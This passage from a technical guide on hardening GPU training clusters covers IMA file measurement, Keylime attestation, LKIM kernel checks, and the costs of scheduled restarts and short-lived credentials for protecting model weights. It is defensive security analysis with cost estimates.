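| Configuration from the network | It arrives after the kernel starts | Scheduler settings |
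| BMC firmware | The BMC is a separate computer | An implant that survives reinstallation |
| Firmware running on GPUs and network cards | PCR 2 covers only the option ROM, which runs on the host | Altered network card firmware |

In the worked build, the root hash in the UKI covers every file in the root image, so the second row applies only to files from outside that image.

NVIDIA calls measured boot unsuitable for the firmware in the last two rows, which is outside UEFI. NICo can't use measured boot on DPUs (network cards with their own processor and operating system) because they have no TPM. NICo sets up the DPU before the host because the host connects to the network through it. A compromised DPU could therefore interfere with the host's traffic without changing the host's PCRs.

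### Measuring files as the node uses them

IMA, the kernel feature behind PCR 10, extends measurement to files that Linux uses after boot. IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* describes three steps:

1. When a program opens or runs a file, the kernel compares the access with the rules in its IMA policy.
2. If a rule applies, the kernel hashes the file's contents.
3. If the hash is new, the kernel adds an entry to the measurement list and extends PCR 10.

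The first entry is the boot aggregate, a hash of PCRs 0 to 9 that links the list to the boot. This is a typical later entry, with the hashes shortened:

```
10  3d1452eb...  ima-ng  sha1:a212d835...  /usr/lib/systemd/systemd
```

Each entry in the node's list of measured files contains the PCR number, the entry's hash and format, and the file's hash and path. The node has to send this list along with the firmware's log.

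The policy determines how useful the list is. Linux's built-in `tcb` policy measures programs, shared libraries, kernel modules, firmware files that the kernel loads, and every file that root opens for reading. The last rule could slow down a training node, because a job running as root would make the kernel hash its datasets and checkpoints. At 2 GB a second, hashing a 1 TB checkpoint would take more than eight minutes.

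*IMA Policy*, in the IMA documentation, advises measuring only stable files such as programs, libraries and system configuration. A verifier has no approved hash for a file that keeps changing, and each change can add another entry to the measurement list. A machine might have 5,000 entries at boot and 100,000 later. If each takes 300 bytes, the longer list is 30 MB. A verifier normally requests only the new entries, but a replacement verifier needs the whole list from every node, which would be 120 GB for 4,000 nodes.

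The IMA measurement list stays in kernel memory until the node restarts. In June 2026, Zohar queued Linux patches that let software save the entries elsewhere and free the memory (*Exporting and deleting IMA measurement records from kernel memory*, 2026). The node must keep the saved entries because a verifier can't replay PCR 10 without them.

IMA also has an appraisal mode, which blocks files instead of only recording them. It compares each file with a signature or hash stored in the file's metadata and denies access if they don't match. Appraisal needs neither a TPM nor a verifier. An operator should test the policy on one node first, because Linux won't boot if the policy file contains an error.

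### Continuous attestation with Keylime

Keylime can repeatedly request a quote of PCR 10 and compare the new IMA entries with an allowlist of file hashes. According to Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, one unlisted file is enough to fail a node, and Keylime then stops polling that node. In the documentation's example, a machine with 781 acceptable entries fails because root ran one new script.

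On day three, IMA would help if the intruder ran a new program to exploit the kernel. The kernel is still intact when that program starts, so it records the program's hash before the exploit runs, and the intruder can't remove the measurement from PCR 10 afterwards. If the intruder instead hijacks a running process, IMA records nothing because no new file is involved.

IMA is also unreliable once an intruder controls the kernel. Thomas and colleagues showed that a compromised kernel could turn it off. *PDRIMA* (2025), which presents a design for measuring software in the protected mode of Arm processors, points out that IMA's extensions, including those for containers, also depend on a correct kernel.

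In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud*, Keylime detected an unlisted script in under a second. The comparison in *TPM-Attest* lists a repeat Keylime check at under three seconds. D'Onghia and Lioy point out that faster attestation gives attackers less time to exploit a compromised system. At 10 gigabits a second, 2 TB of weights take about 27 minutes to copy, so a check every five minutes could interrupt the theft, but it would probably come too late to stop someone copying a storage key.

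The bare-metal study also timed a Linux kernel compilation with IMA measuring all of the activity, and found no noticeable overhead. Compilation opens many files and starts many programs, so IMA should have even less effect on a training job that spends most of its time on the GPU, provided the policy excludes the job's data.

### False alarms and missed files

Maintaining the allowlist is the larger burden. False alarms occur after operating system updates, as mentioned earlier, and Sasaki and colleagues report that Ruffin and others found five weaknesses that let attackers evade IMA-based detection. Generating the allowlist dynamically reduced both problems. In a cluster, the build system can generate it along with the other reference values.

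Containers make the list much harder to maintain. Each job brings its own files, which its owner may rebuild daily. If 20 teams each rebuild an image of 30,000 files every day, the verifier may need 600,000 new hashes a day. Keylime's example policy avoids this by ignoring container file systems, with the comment that users almost always want to do so. But on many GPU nodes, the training program runs in a container, so this policy would not check its files. The operator can instead approve the hash of each container image and have the node check it before starting the job.

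The verifier can instead check file signatures rather than hashes. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 includes signatures in its packages, so the verifier needs only the signing keys, and routine updates no longer cause failures. However, the Keylime project warns that signatures don't protect against renamed files or old versions that are still validly signed. An invalid signature also stays in the IMA list until the node restarts, so an administrator's mistake can interrupt a long run.

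In 2025 Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, raised two other problems with Linux developers:

- **Repeated files.** IMA normally records each hash only once per boot. If an old, vulnerable program runs again after an update has replaced it, the list may not show this. The kernel option `CONFIG_IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE` allows repeated entries, and a restart begins a new list.
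- **Scripts.** If a user passes a script to an interpreter such as Python, a policy that measures only programs records the interpreter but not the script. Linux now has a way for interpreters to ask the kernel to check a script, but each interpreter has to support it.

Keylime's example policy would add little to the worked build. dm-verity already protects the root image, so an intruder would put new programs in a temporary file system, a container or the local cache, and the example policy does not cover the first two. An operator with read-only images should write a policy for the writable areas and mount temporary file systems with `noexec`, which stops programs from running directly from them. The documentation for Kairos, a Linux distribution built around read-only images, describes a similar use of Keylime for the persistent part of the disk and for configuration directories.

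Even a perfect policy can't show what a file contains now, because the IMA list records only what the file contained when the system accessed it (Keylime, *Attestation Security*).

### Inspecting the running kernel

Detecting the day-three kernel compromise requires a tool that examines memory. Thomas and colleagues at the University of Kansas, MITRE and the NSA used the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM), which checks whether the kernel's loaded code, function pointers and other important structures are still correct. In one test, they loaded a malicious kernel module, and the next LKIM check detected it.

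A full attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, of which LKIM took 5.05. With a check every 15 seconds, a message-filtering application handled 1.3% fewer requests, and compiling a kernel took 2.3% longer. The tests ran on a four-core desktop with an emulated TPM, so an operator would have to repeat the measurements on a GPU node.

A large training job may slow down more than these figures suggest, because it often has to wait for its slowest node. If 512 nodes each run a 5.48-second check at a random time every hour, at least one is running a check 54% of the time. If they all run it at once, that falls to 0.15%. It is therefore better to check a job's nodes simultaneously, but at an unpredictable moment so that an intruder can't prepare.

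LKIM can miss an intruder who alters the kernel briefly and restores it before the next check. It also gets its information from the kernel it is checking, so an intruder who knows how it works might be able to feed it false information. Thomas and colleagues exclude such an intruder from their claims and recommend running LKIM in a separate virtual machine. On a bare-metal GPU node, that would mean adding a hypervisor.

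LKIM also doesn't check ordinary programs. Thomas and colleagues protect their own programs by starting a new process for each message, so a malicious message can't corrupt the handling of later ones. This method doesn't suit a training process, which has to keep running for weeks, but an operator could use it for smaller services that accept outside input.

### What each measure costs a long run

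| Measure | Part of the gap it narrows | Cost to a 60-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only root image with dm-verity | Altered system files | Updates need a new image and a restart |
| Kernel lockdown | Root loading unsigned modules or writing to kernel memory | Almost none, though some debugging tools may stop working |
| IMA with Keylime | New or altered files that the node uses after boot | Allowlist maintenance, and false alarms that can stop the job |
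| LKIM | Lasting changes to the kernel | 1–2% in desktop tests with very frequent checks |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen credential after it expires | The renewal service has to stay available |
| Scheduled restarts | Malware that exists only in memory | About 15 minutes each, plus saving and reloading a checkpoint |
| Device attestation | BMC, GPU and network card firmware | Little if done between jobs, but each device needs its own reference values |

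Read-only images and lockdown are worth using on every node because they add almost no overhead to a running job. Neither stops an attacker from exploiting a kernel flaw, so the operator also has to limit how long an intruder can stay and what they can reach.

**Restart intervals.** These estimates are for a 512-node job at the B200 price used earlier, with 15 minutes per restart and no allowance for checkpoints:

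| Restart interval | Longest stay for malware in memory | Restarts in 60 days | Computing time lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 0 | 0% | $0 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 1 | 0.02% | $9,700 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 8 | 0.14% | $78,000 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 59 | 1.0% | $575,000 |

Weekly restarts seem a reasonable compromise for a job with valuable weights. If a hardware fault stops the job, restarting every node then can replace the next scheduled restart. Each restart should also install any available kernel fixes, because otherwise an intruder can exploit the same flaw again within minutes.

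The restart has to reset the hardware, which the operator can confirm from the TPM's reset count. Linux can use kexec to start a new kernel directly from the old one, which is faster but doesn't rerun the firmware or reset the PCRs. The old kernel also controls the handover, so a compromised one could alter the new kernel.

**Credential intervals.** An intruder who stays on the node keeps access even when credentials are short-lived, because the node can get a new one with each valid boot quote. Short lifetimes do let the operator cut off a node by refusing to renew its credential. They also limit how long a copied credential works elsewhere, though the eight hours suggested earlier still gives a thief plenty of time to use it.

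Separate credentials for reading and writing reduce this risk. A job needs to read the model store when it starts, so the credential for reading it can expire after perhaps 30 minutes. For the rest of the run, the job may need permission only to write checkpoints and read its own training data. An intruder who gets in on day three could still take the weights from the node's memory, but couldn't use the node's credentials to download other models. If the job restarts, its nodes have to pass attestation again before they can read a checkpoint.

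Restarting the host doesn't remove an implant from the BMC and may leave altered firmware on a GPU or network card, so the operator should check these devices during the same maintenance stop. GPUs with confidential computing already provide signed evidence. According to Keylime's documentation, hardware authentication is expected to become more common as manufacturers adopt SPDM. If a device can't provide signed evidence, the operator can reinstall its firmware between jobs.
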